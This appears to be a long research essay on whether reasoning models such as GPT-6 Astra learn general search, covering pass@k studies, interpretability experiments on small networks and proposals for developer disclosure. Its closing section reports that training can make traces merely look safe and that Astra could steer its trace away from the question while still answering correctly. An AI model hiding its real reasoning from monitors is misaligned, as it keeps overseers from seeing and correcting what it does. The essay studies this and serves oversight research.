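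At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This rules out trying actions at random until something worked, which would have taken far more actions. Astra may have saved actions by simulating several plans before acting, in its hidden reasoning or its activations, or by recognising the kind of game after a few moves and using a method it already had.

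Astra's notes don't show which of these possibilities is correct. With the standard harness, Astra developed a compact notation for recording the positions of objects and the steps of a plan, such as which mechanism to extend and by how much. The examples in ARC Prize's report show that it kept track of the game's state and planned several steps ahead. These examples list the steps Astra intended to take, but a search would also involve options it considered and rejected.

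In a separate experiment, Astra could run code in a sandbox. It wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle guards and moving patrols. The search is easy to identify here because it is in the code. Astra can evidently write search algorithms when they are useful, but this doesn't mean it runs a search without code.

ARC Prize had gone through 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, alongside the models' readable reasoning, to find where each formed a wrong idea about a game. With Astra, the testers could not see the reasoning that their own software passed from one request to the next. They describe Astra's result as progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

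### Comparing trained models with their base models

None of these tests shows what reinforcement learning contributed. To find out, researchers compare a reasoning model with its base model and allow both many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

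pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all wrong. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and *k* = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 is 78%. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large *k*. The following example uses invented numbers for a benchmark with two problems.

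| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported similar results in a paper that asked whether reinforcement learning gives models reasoning capacity beyond the base model's. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training often improved pass@1 but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. This is the main evidence for the better-selection explanation.

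Large values of *k* can overstate the base model's ability, however. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer with probability 63%. One correct answer among hundreds of attempts is therefore poor evidence that the model can solve the problem, unless someone also checks the working. Guessing is much less of a concern with puzzles that require a full list of moves.

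Apple's researchers similarly compared models with and without thinking, using equal numbers of tokens. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. The thinking models did better on the 2024 AIME, by a wider margin on the 2025 AIME, and better on puzzles of medium difficulty. These results don't clearly contradict Yue and colleagues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking is one model in two modes. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of writing a trace rather than the effect of reinforcement learning.

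*ProRL*, also from 2025, replied more directly, arguing that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve if it continues for long enough. Results from 2026 give each side some support. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model solved after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model got them all wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but when the researchers let it sample its answers, it solved 23.5% of them on average in one attempt and all 29 within 64. Training had made solutions the model could already produce more likely. The researchers also continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they ignored improvements in formatting. They call this a modest gain in reasoning.

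*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* explains why standard training tends to keep a model within its base model's range. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model earns no reward to learn from, so it learns least from problems that require a new approach. The paper proposes a curriculum, which generally means working up to hard problems through easier ones.

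The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning can only make a model better at selecting among answers it can already produce. It cites a proof that such training cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small, so whether it "never" produces a correct answer depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

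Suppose a solution needs 30 good decisions in a row and the base model makes each with probability 0.5. It would need about 740 million attempts for an even chance of one success. If training on shorter problems raises the probability per decision to 0.95, the model succeeds in 21% of attempts. In practice, the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach, although one could say that training only selected a solution the base model could already produce. The distinction between selection and new ability is clear when the base model needs 64 attempts, but it becomes largely a matter of wording when the base model needs hundreds of millions.

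Outsiders cannot run this comparison on the strongest models, because it requires the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the developers of closed models provide access only to the final version. Turning reasoning off does not restore the earlier model, since the parameters still reflect the training. Some open-weight models also lack a public base version, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI released only after its reasoning training. Even with a true base model, researchers would need to know whether its pretraining data contained traces from other reasoning models. Otherwise, they might credit the base model with a skill that reinforcement learning had produced in another model.

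### Open research problems

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and an OpenAI reasoning model had already solved the unit distance problem in May 2026.

These results show that models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. A new proof can still combine known techniques, and finding the right combination may take a long search, a good analogy or both. The finished proof doesn't show which the model used, and for the unit distance problem OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the reasoning.

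The number of failures also matters, because developers can try many problems, many times each, and publish only the successes. If a company gave a model 1,000 open problems and the model had a 0.5% chance of solving each, it would solve five on average and fail on the rest. Developers can also have a model guess many proofs and use software to reject the wrong ones. To estimate how well a model generalises, readers would need to know which problems the company tried and how many attempts it made. Outside testers could avoid this difficulty by choosing the problems and the number of attempts in advance and reporting every result.

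Success in mathematics may not carry over to other kinds of research, because the feedback differs. A proof checker can quickly establish whether a proof is valid, while an experiment can be slow and expensive, and its result may be due to chance. A search procedure depends on how well it can evaluate its attempts, so the same procedure could succeed in mathematics and fail in a laboratory. Alternatively, a model might have good heuristics for mathematics and poor ones for designing experiments. Testing one model on both kinds of problem would show how far its ability extends, but not which of these causes explains a failure on the experiments.

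## Looking inside the network for a search algorithm

High scores on new puzzles don't show whether a model searched or applied a good heuristic. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can look in its activations for the states, moves and evaluations of a search. They have found a working search algorithm in small networks this way, but in large reasoning models they have so far found only parts that a search could use.

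### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers for every token, here called the token's internal state. Suppose a network is given a graph made of two chains, r→a→c→X and s→b→d→Y, and must output X or Y, whichever r leads to. A network that searches forward from r should represent a, then c, then X. Researchers have four main ways to check whether a network does this.

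In probing, the researcher runs the network on thousands of graphs, labels each internal state with the node that a search would have reached by then, and trains a small classifier on most of the graphs to predict the node from the state. If the classifier predicts the node correctly on the remaining graphs, the states contain that information. Researchers usually choose a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums, because a more flexible one could work out the answer itself. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) warn in *Truth as a Trajectory* that even linear classifiers can pick up surface word patterns instead of reasoning.

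Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of similarity, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes a node. Suppose the nodes one step from the start are {a, b} in one graph, {a, e} in a second and {f, g} in a third. The first two sets share a node, and the third has none in common with them. If the network represents these sets, its states for the first two graphs should be more similar to each other than to its state for the third. With many graphs, the researcher computes how much the sets differ for every pair of graphs, does the same for the states, and measures how well the two rankings of the pairs agree.

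Probing and similarity analysis show only correlation, because a network can hold information it never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found an example in rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the model should end the second with a word such as "night". In the largest models of three open-weight families, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the states at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those states with states from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

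This kind of replacement, called activation patching, tests for causation because the researcher changes one thing and observes the effect. In the graph of two chains, a researcher could redirect a→c to a→d and b→d to b→c, so that r leads to Y. They would run the network on the edited graph until it reached d, then copy its internal state into a run on the original graph. A network that searches from its current state would follow d→Y and answer Y, although r leads to X in the original graph. If the researcher copied the state from one step earlier, when both runs had only reached a, the answer should stay X.

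The other causal method is to remove components, mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which transform the information at one token. The researcher replaces a component's output with its average over many problems, so that it carries no information about the current problem, and checks whether the answers change. The researcher repeats this until removing any other component would damage the behaviour too much. The remaining components form a small circuit that can produce the behaviour on its own.

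Causal tests can mislead too. When a component is removed, another part of the network may take over its role, making the component look unimportant. An inserted state may also be unlike anything the network normally produces, in which case the network's response may reveal little about how it usually works.

### Planning in chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers found early examples of learned look-ahead in networks that play games. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, who found evidence that a chess-playing network internally represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without building in a planner. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. Researchers later decoded planned box movements from networks of this type and changed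 the networks' behaviour by editing those plans.

Training can therefore produce internal planning that nobody programmed. But each of these networks was trained on one game with fixed rules, whereas a general search process has to work with rules that are new to the model.

### How training data decide whether a network learns to search

Whether a network learns to search depends heavily on how often its training problems require it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, which appeared at ICLR 2025, Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a graph, a start and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps that the network must search before it can tell the right exit from the wrong ones:

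lookahead = min(length of the right path, length of the longest wrong path)

If the goal is five steps away and the only wrong path ends after three, the lookahead is three, since by then the network can rule out the wrong path.

The researchers trained copies of a six-layer network on 883 million examples each. They trained one copy on random graphs, which mostly have a lookahead of one or two, and another on star graphs, in which chains of equal length spread out from the start. For the other copies, they designed a balanced generator that made every lookahead equally common and removed the cues a heuristic could use.

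| Training graphs | Random graphs | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Stars | 65% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The network trained on random graphs appears to perform very well until it is tested on problems with a lookahead of five, which were very rare in its training data. The same architecture solves all of these problems after balanced training, so the failure came from the data. Even with good data, the network's search depth was limited. The copy trained on lookaheads up to 12 handled a lookahead of 14, but its accuracy fell to 49% at 20.

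To find out how the successful networks worked, the researchers altered attention weights one at a time to see which mattered, then changed the input to see what information each depended on. They found that the network merges paths. If it has recorded that node 1 leads to node 3 and that node 3 leads to node 5, the next layer can record that node 1 leads to node 5. The set of nodes recorded as reachable can therefore double at each layer. The researchers traced an unbroken chain of these merges in 92–99% of problems for the network with full balanced training, compared with at most 5% for an untrained one.

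They also found such chains in 88% of the lookahead-five problems for the network trained on random graphs, which solved only 26% of lookahead-five problems. Apparently a network can carry out the steps of the right path without selecting that path over the others, so finding parts of a search algorithm is not enough to show that a model searches successfully.

The paper's pessimism about scale is based on models of up to 60 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Transformers are also capable of representing search, so the obstacle must be something else. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) notes earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out depth-first search. It treats as an open problem the question of when training on written traces leads to such an algorithm, and offers its own analysis.

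### Five versions of one small network

Cheng and Zhang, whose graphs earlier illustrated the frontier of a breadth-first search, asked whether the form of a model's thinking affects the algorithm it learns. In September 2026 they compared five versions of a four-layer network with about 2.6 million parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary. Each version started from random parameters and trained on the same 400,000 problems, in which the right candidate was three to six steps, or hops, from the start. In the test problems, it was seven to twelve hops away.

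| Version | Between question and answer | 3–6 hops | 7–12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Weakest, and varied between training runs | Well below the latent versions |
| Written trace | A proof in text | High, but falling with depth | Worst |
| Pause tokens | Six identical filler tokens | Close behind the latent versions | Well below the latent versions |
| Full latent | Six internal states, each fed into the next step without becoming text | Nearly perfect | Second best |
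| Bottleneck latent | The same, but the answer can draw only on those six states | Nearly perfect | Best |

Only the written-trace version was trained on worked solutions, and it generalised worst. The two latent versions were trained only on the answers, so they had to learn their own method.

Cheng and Zhang shuffled the names of the nodes, the order of the statements and the positions of the candidates, but the training graphs still contained two cues. First, the correct candidate had fewer incoming edges, as in the earlier worked example. Second, among the nodes one step from the start, the one on the correct path tended to have fewer incoming and more outgoing edges. Cheng and Zhang tested each cue with matched pairs of graphs.

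To test the cue about candidates, they redirected one or two edges that were not on the path to the answer. These edges pointed to the right candidate in one graph of each pair and to the wrong candidate in the other. The direct and pause-token versions did much worse when the right candidate had more incoming edges. Performance changed much less for the latent versions and hardly at all for the written-trace version.

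On this test alone, the written-trace version would have seemed free of shortcuts. But it has to name a node next to the start first, which exposes it to the other cue. In a second set of pairs, Cheng and Zhang varied whether the node on the right path had fewer incoming edges relative to outgoing ones. The written-trace version tended to choose the node with this pattern even when it led the wrong way, and its final answers were also less accurate. The other versions were barely affected.

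A reader of those traces would see a proof written one statement at a time, with no sign that edge counts influenced the first statement. The text looks like the result of finding a route, but no general search produced it. The tester's choice of which shortcuts to consider also matters, because the form of a model's output can allow shortcuts that other models don't have.

But the test of depth has a weakness, because Cheng and Zhang made the longer problems with a different generator. It builds two chains of equal length and adds extra edges only to nodes outside them. Each candidate therefore has exactly one incoming edge, so the cue that helped the direct and pause-token versions is gone. Those versions might have scored lower on such graphs even at familiar depths. The written-trace version also had to write longer proofs than any it was trained on, which is difficult in itself.

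### The search circuit in the bottleneck version

Similarity analysis gave the first sign of a search in the latent versions. Their later thinking steps matched nodes further from the start, even on problems deeper than those in training. The direct and pause-token versions showed almost no such alignment. The written-trace version showed some, even though it generalised worst, which is a good reason not to rely on similarity alone.

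Cheng and Zhang therefore transplanted states between pairs of eight-hop problems that differed at one depth, much as in the example with two chains. In the bottleneck version, transplants could redirect the answer from an early thinking step onwards if the problems differed near the start of the path, but only at later steps if they differed near the end. A search that moves outwards from the start should behave this way. The pattern was absent with pause tokens and less clear in the full latent version, which may therefore generalise by a somewhat different method.

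The search can cover more than one hop per step, since six steps can solve a twelve-hop problem. The bottleneck version did about as well with five or seven steps as with the six it was trained on.

To find the components responsible, the researchers started with all 20 in the network: 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks. They removed components one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit matched at least 90% of the full network's choices and closely reproduced the strength of its preference for one candidate. Eight components were left.

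| What remained | Agreement with the full network, 7–12 hops |
|---|---|
| The eight selected components | 90.9% |
| Eight components chosen at random | 55.8% |
| The other twelve components | 52.7% |

These figures come from new graphs, so the 90% threshold did not guarantee the result. Two networks that guessed independently between two candidates would agree half the time. The circuit also preserved most of the transplants' effect. At the most sensitive step, a transplant raised the share of switched answers by 63.9 percentage points in the circuit and 69.9 in the full network. However, Cheng and Zhang removed components only from the thinking steps and left the network intact where it reads the question and produces the answer, so the eight components are not a complete solver.

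In this circuit, one attention head looks up statements about the node that the search has reached. If the search is at a, the head finds "a is c" and retrieves c. A feed-forward block helps write c into the next state, and the head can then look up statements about c. Several heads compare the current state with the two candidates. The network reuses the same components at every step, which helps explain how it can search deeper than its training problems required.

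This is direct evidence that a network can learn a search that works beyond its training depth and never appears as text. The network outputs only an answer. But the search generalises only to greater depths. Cheng and Zhang did not test it on another kind of problem, and the circuit depends on statements of the form "A is B".

The result also doesn't show that written reasoning generalises worse than latent reasoning. The written-trace version was trained only on shortest proofs, which contain no failed branches or corrections, and it had no reinforcement learning. Training on traces with dead ends helped Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown model, so a sixth version trained that way would have been a fairer comparison with commercial reasoning models.

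### Search-like patterns that do no work

Other researchers have found search-like patterns in latent models that hardly affect the models' answers. Many of these studies concern Coconut, a method that gradually replaces a language model's written steps with internal states. Coconut's developers reported that these states represent several possible next nodes and then narrow them down, as in a breadth-first search.

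In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared Coconut with a control that had the same training schedule but used filler tokens instead of feeding states back into the network. The control showed the same pattern. The researchers then removed Coconut's latent steps and the control's filler tokens, and measured accuracy again. CODI, another latent method, compresses written reasoning into internal states.

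| Model | Graph problems | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut appeared to search on graph problems, but it did just as well on them without the steps that seemed to contain the search. It did need its latent steps for arithmetic, and strongly amplifying certain directions in those steps could still change its answers on graph problems. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's use of its latent steps is a matter of degree, and that researchers need both matched controls and causal tests before calling a readable pattern a mechanism.

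This does not contradict Cheng and Zhang's result, because they did run causal tests and trained their networks from scratch. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that training from scratch makes a difference. When they fine-tuned pretrained models with Coconut, removing the latent steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first step, so the models had apparently found it while reading the question. In a two-layer network trained from scratch, removing the steps lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

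That collapse probably exaggerates how much the latent steps contribute. In training, the network had to name the first node on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. With no latent steps, it may name a node near the start instead of either candidate, which would explain a score far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two.

Training from scratch does not guarantee useful latent steps either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained a narrow twelve-layer network with about as many parameters as the two-layer one. It scored 72.4% with its latent steps and 70.0% without them. Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck makes the steps harder to bypass, because the network cannot access the question when it answers. This probably helps explain why the clearest search circuit was found in their network.

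Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, decoded a latent reasoning model's preferred answer at each step on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option and then switched, usually towards the right answer. Its exploration was 54% shorter when the researchers replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, so the process evidently depends on how difficult the choice is. These findings do not show that the model is searching, however, because a model that slowly gathers evidence for each option would also switch more often when the options are close.

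### Evidence from large open-weight reasoning models

Researchers have applied similar methods to models thousands of times larger than Cheng and Zhang's, but mostly to study individual parts of a search. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown with DeepSeek-R1's recipe to study how it checks its answers. This training made the model's traces very regular and easier to analyse. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its solutions. Lee and colleagues found similar components in the base model and in a general-purpose R1 model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have built on an existing checking mechanism, which fits the explanation that it mainly helps a model select among things it can already do.

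Other researchers have looked for a direction in the activations that controls backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes the calculation for an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces:

v = average state near backtracking − average state over all traces

Adding *v* to the model's states should make backtracking more likely, and subtracting *v* should make it less likely. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports controlling backtracking this way in several models of this family. Kharlapenko and colleagues summarise the study of the eight-billion-parameter model as showing that reasoning training reuses directions already present in the base model.

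Using *v* to control backtracking does not yet show that *v* controls search. GPT-4o labelled the backtracking sentences from their text, so *v* might only control how often the model writes phrases such as "wait". A better test would use puzzles with known dead ends. If *v* is part of a search, adding it should make the model abandon branches that lead to dead ends more often than branches that can still reach a solution.

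*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a large reasoning model on unfamiliar planning problems. The researchers gave QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, 300 four-block Blocksworld puzzles. It solved 96% of them when they used ordinary names, but only 35% when they used misleading ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The misleading names also lengthened its traces from about 3,600 tokens to 16,000.

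The researchers made 14 further sets of names and tracked the internal states for each action. Over the first 7,000 tokens or so, the states for "attack" became more like those for words with the same role in the other sets. To test whether this helped, they took such states from successful traces and mixed them into the early part of new ones:

new state = ⅔ × original state + ⅓ × inserted state

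They also rescaled the result to its original size. Accuracy rose by up to about ten percentage points for some sets of names, but by less on average. Inserting random vectors in early layers also helped, perhaps because they weakened the words' misleading everyday meanings. From layer 20 onwards, the meaningful states helped more than random vectors, and averages over all the sets of names helped most. In the opposite experiment, subtracting the adapted states lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting shuffled ones did.

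QwQ-32B therefore seems to learn what unfamiliar moves mean as it writes, and to benefit from this. A general search process would need that ability, but so would a heuristic that works whatever the moves are called. The base model developed similar representations when given QwQ's traces, so the ability probably did not come from reasoning training. The training added the tendency to write at enough length to use it.

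One set of names consisted of random strings. With these names, QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens. Random strings may therefore make a puzzle easier to recognise than misleading words do. This matters for tests like the one by Corrêa and colleagues, who used random strings to hide the names in their planning tasks.

Studying a large model's internals can sometimes identify a particular algorithm it uses. *Towards Surfacing Model Algorithms with Meta-Tokens* examined how Qwen3.6-27B finds the least common multiple of two numbers without writing any steps. One method is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, this gives 2,430 / 9 = 270. By changing the internal value of the divisor from 9 to 3, the researchers could make the model answer 810, which is 2,430 / 3. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to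 produce that exact answer. This calculation involves no search, but the same kind of evidence would be convincing for a search algorithm, where changing a single internal evaluation should send the model down a predictable branch.

### What stops these methods at the frontier

Outsiders cannot probe or patch a closed model, but its developer can. Anthropic has applied a tool called the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the tool estimates how a small change in an internal state affects the network's final state, averaged over many texts and later tokens:

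J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(internal state)

Applying *J* to a state gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For example, when the question is the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, "Mars" appears on the list before the model answers. According to the study of Qwen3.6-27B, replacing "Mars" with "Earth" changes Claude's answer from red to blue.

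This is a promising way to find unwritten intermediate results, but its basic form reads one word at a time, and no single word describes a partly solved Sudoku with several possibilities still open in many cells. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the tool is likely to be useful largely for generating hypotheses, which researchers would then have to test by other means.

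Even with full access to the parameters, researchers would have the harder problem of knowing what to look for. Cheng and Zhang could compare their network with a search because they knew which nodes a search would reach at every step. Nobody knows this for a research problem in mathematics, where the possible moves include any lemma or construction the model might use. Researchers can use puzzles with known states instead, but then they learn only how the model solves those puzzles.

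The most detailed methods are also too expensive. The number of runs needed to trace the small networks of *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* grows as

layers × (input length)² × problems × features altered

QwQ-32B has 64 layers and writes about 16,000 tokens on a renamed Blocksworld puzzle. Tracing one altered feature through one such puzzle would take about 16 billion runs, even if each layer had only one attention head. Methods that need less compute, such as patching whole layers, give much less detail.

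In a reasoning model, the search may also be spread over both text and activations. The model might compare several moves internally, write down the best one, and return to a different one 5,000 tokens later. Removing a component for one token would test only a small part of this process. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) offers one way to connect text and activations. It takes the internal state at a single token of a written solution and inserts it into a run in which the model must answer at once. This can show which parts of a trace carry information that the model can use, but not how the model decided what to write next. If GPT-6 Astra does use recurrent depth, as press reports say, researchers would also have to follow its states through every round of the loop.

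Finding a circuit for one puzzle doesn't show that a model has a general search process. A stronger experiment would find the components that a model uses to abandon bad branches in Countdown, disable them, and test the model on Countdown, Sokoban and proofs. If the model could still do the arithmetic, push the boxes and write valid proof steps, but no longer recovered from dead ends in any of the three, its search would depend on shared components. If it lost this ability only in Countdown, it would more likely have separate methods for separate problems. Lee and colleagues looked for their Countdown components in a general-purpose R1 model, but finding similar components is weaker evidence than showing that several kinds of problem depend on them.

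## What developers would have to disclose

Anyone with an account can give a closed model new puzzles and check its answers. Most other tests require the developer to share more, such as reasoning traces, facts about training, the model's parameters or earlier versions of the model. Each of these helps rule out a different alternative to the explanation that the model has a general search process.

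### What each kind of access makes testable

In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saved during training.

| Access | Tests it allows | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | New puzzles at stated depths, with matched controls | A particular shortcut; a template of fixed length | Better heuristics, repeated guessing, outside code |
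| Token counts and summaries | Comparing effort on puzzles with few and many dead ends | Immediate recognition | Whether the extra tokens went on search or on rechecking |
| Raw traces | Checking every move, verdict and return | Imitation of the look of search, if the verdicts are correct | Whether the text produced the answer |
| Editing traces and rerunning | Deleting the record of a failed branch; replacing steps with filler | A written search that played no part in the answer | Whether the candidates came from memory |
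| Facts about training data and rewards | Fixing the training range; learning whether graders scored the trace | Practice on the same kind of puzzle; search-like text that the reward favoured | How the model found the answer |
| Checkpoints and the base model | pass@k before, during and after reinforcement learning | Better selection | How widely the process works |
| Weights or activations | Probing, patching and disabling components | Separate heuristics for separate domains | Search on problems whose states nobody can list |

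A developer could describe its training in detail without releasing any traces, so these kinds of access aren't levels that each include the one before. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also separates access to a model from information about it, and treats the time allowed for testing separately. In the paper's scheme, testers with black-box access can only query the model and read its output, which sometimes includes the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access adds full activations and the ability to train the model further.

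Editing experiments would need far fewer runs if developers disclosed one grey-box item, log-probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Without them, a tester needs about 400 runs to estimate a probability near one half to within five percentage points. A tester who has them can cut the trace short, demand a one-token answer and read its probability from a single run.

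### Why traces and training facts need each other

If a company publishes every raw trace but nothing about training, readers can check whether the model searched but not whether the puzzle was unfamiliar, because that depends on the range of puzzles used in training. The traces of the model that won the cryptarithm competition could pass every check on moves and verdicts, and only someone who knows about its memorised catalogue can see how narrow the method is.

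Facts about the reward matter for the same reason. If a grader rewarded text that resembled careful exploration, training encouraged the model to write such text whether or not it helped. If the reward depended only on answers, the backtracking is slightly better evidence.

Knowing everything about training is not enough either. In the DataAlchemy experiments, some models got every answer right and every trace wrong when two operations came in a new order. Someone with the training data and the answers but not the traces could easily have concluded that the models had applied the operations in the new order.

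### A request for the smallest useful package

Suppose a company announces that its closed model "has learned to search". An outsider first needs a version of the claim that could turn out to be false, such as "The model solves kinds of puzzle absent from its training by writing down candidates and rejecting bad ones, and reinforcement learning gave it this ability."

The outsider then writes three private puzzle generators with different structures, one of them for a version of the token-exchange game. Each puzzle has four options at every turn and a single solution 12 moves long, and half the puzzles punish the obvious shortcut. The outsider runs 400 of them through the ordinary paid service, which needs no special permission, and asks the company for five things:

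1. **A search of the training data.** After the runs, the outsider reveals the generators, and the company reports whether any stage of training included puzzles with the same structure, and how deep they went.
2. **A statement about rewards and serving.** The company says whether any reward depended on the text of the trace, and whether the service chooses among several traces before it answers.
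3. **Raw traces for 100 of the 400 puzzles.** The outsider picks them at random.
4. **Reruns of 40 edited traces.** Each runs ten times with the record of one failed branch and ten times without it. The company returns only the next candidate that the model tries.
5. **Results for the base model.** The company gives it the same puzzles, with 256 attempts at each, and returns the number of successes.

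The package leaves out the parameters, the architecture, the training algorithm and the training data themselves. Of the items it includes, the first shows whether the puzzles were already familiar to the model, and the second shows whether outside code did the selecting. The traces show whether the verdicts are correct, the reruns show whether the model uses them, and the base model shows whether the ability came from reinforcement learning.

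The third item is useless if the company can choose or edit the traces. Some developers already send customers the full trace in encrypted form, so the outsider could prevent this by storing the encrypted blocks during the runs and only afterwards telling the company which ones to decrypt. An independent evaluator with access to the key could confirm that the company had decrypted them honestly.

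The sample size follows from a simple formula. If *n* random traces all turn out to be free of some fault, then with 95% confidence the share of faulty traces is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 traces this is about 3%.

Suppose the company reports that it found nothing similar in its training data, that its rewards ignored the trace, and that the service runs only one trace per question. Suppose also that the model solves 82% of the puzzles, with similar scores on all three kinds and on both halves. In the sampled traces, 97% of verdicts on live states are correct, as are 97% of those on dead states. Deleting the record of a failed branch raises the share of runs in which the model tries that branch next from 5% to 45%. These invented results would be good evidence that the model searches in its trace and does so on more than one kind of problem.

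The last part of the claim then depends on the base model's results. Blind guessing has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of solving a given puzzle within 256 attempts, so any appreciable success rate would reflect more than luck. If the base model solves 70% of the puzzles at least once, and its successful traces contain the same kind of search, reinforcement learning has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model solves only 2%, the company's claim is much stronger.

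The package can also be inconclusive. If deleting the failed branch makes no difference, the model may be tracking its options in its activations, and the outsider would need access to those. The first item also depends on the company's honesty and on what it counts as the same structure. An evaluator with access to the training data could check this, though searching a huge body of text for disguised versions of a puzzle is hard.

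### The developers' case against disclosure

The commercial argument against publishing raw traces is that rivals could train on them. Ren and colleagues made a base model much better at competition mathematics by training it on about 20,000 Countdown traces, so even traces about toy puzzles are worth copying in large numbers. This is a serious objection to publishing traces for every request, but 100 traces are only about half a percent of the number Ren and colleagues used.

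Deeper access can reveal other secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers used log-probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

A second argument against disclosing raw traces is that they can contain harmful content. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A raw trace of that work could serve as instructions for an attack. But the argument barely applies to token puzzles and mazes, which are also the problems on which a program can check a search.

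The third argument is that traces may stop being informative if developers make them public. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, considered asking developers to show traces to users, who could then report problems, but decided to make no recommendation either way. A company whose customers can read its models' traces has legal and reputational reasons to train the models to produce traces that "look safe", and that training may remove the signs that a monitor needs. Training can also put indirect pressure on traces. If the people who rate a model's answers see its traces, the traces can influence their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings can pass the influence on even if its input never includes traces.

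A similar danger applies to search. If customers and reviewers took visible backtracking as a sign of intelligence, developers would profit from training models to produce it, and backtracking would lose what little value it has as evidence. Recent models could probably learn to produce it easily. OpenAI tested how well its models follow instructions about the form of their traces, such as avoiding certain words. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, Astra was instructed to think about anything except the question. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was still correct.

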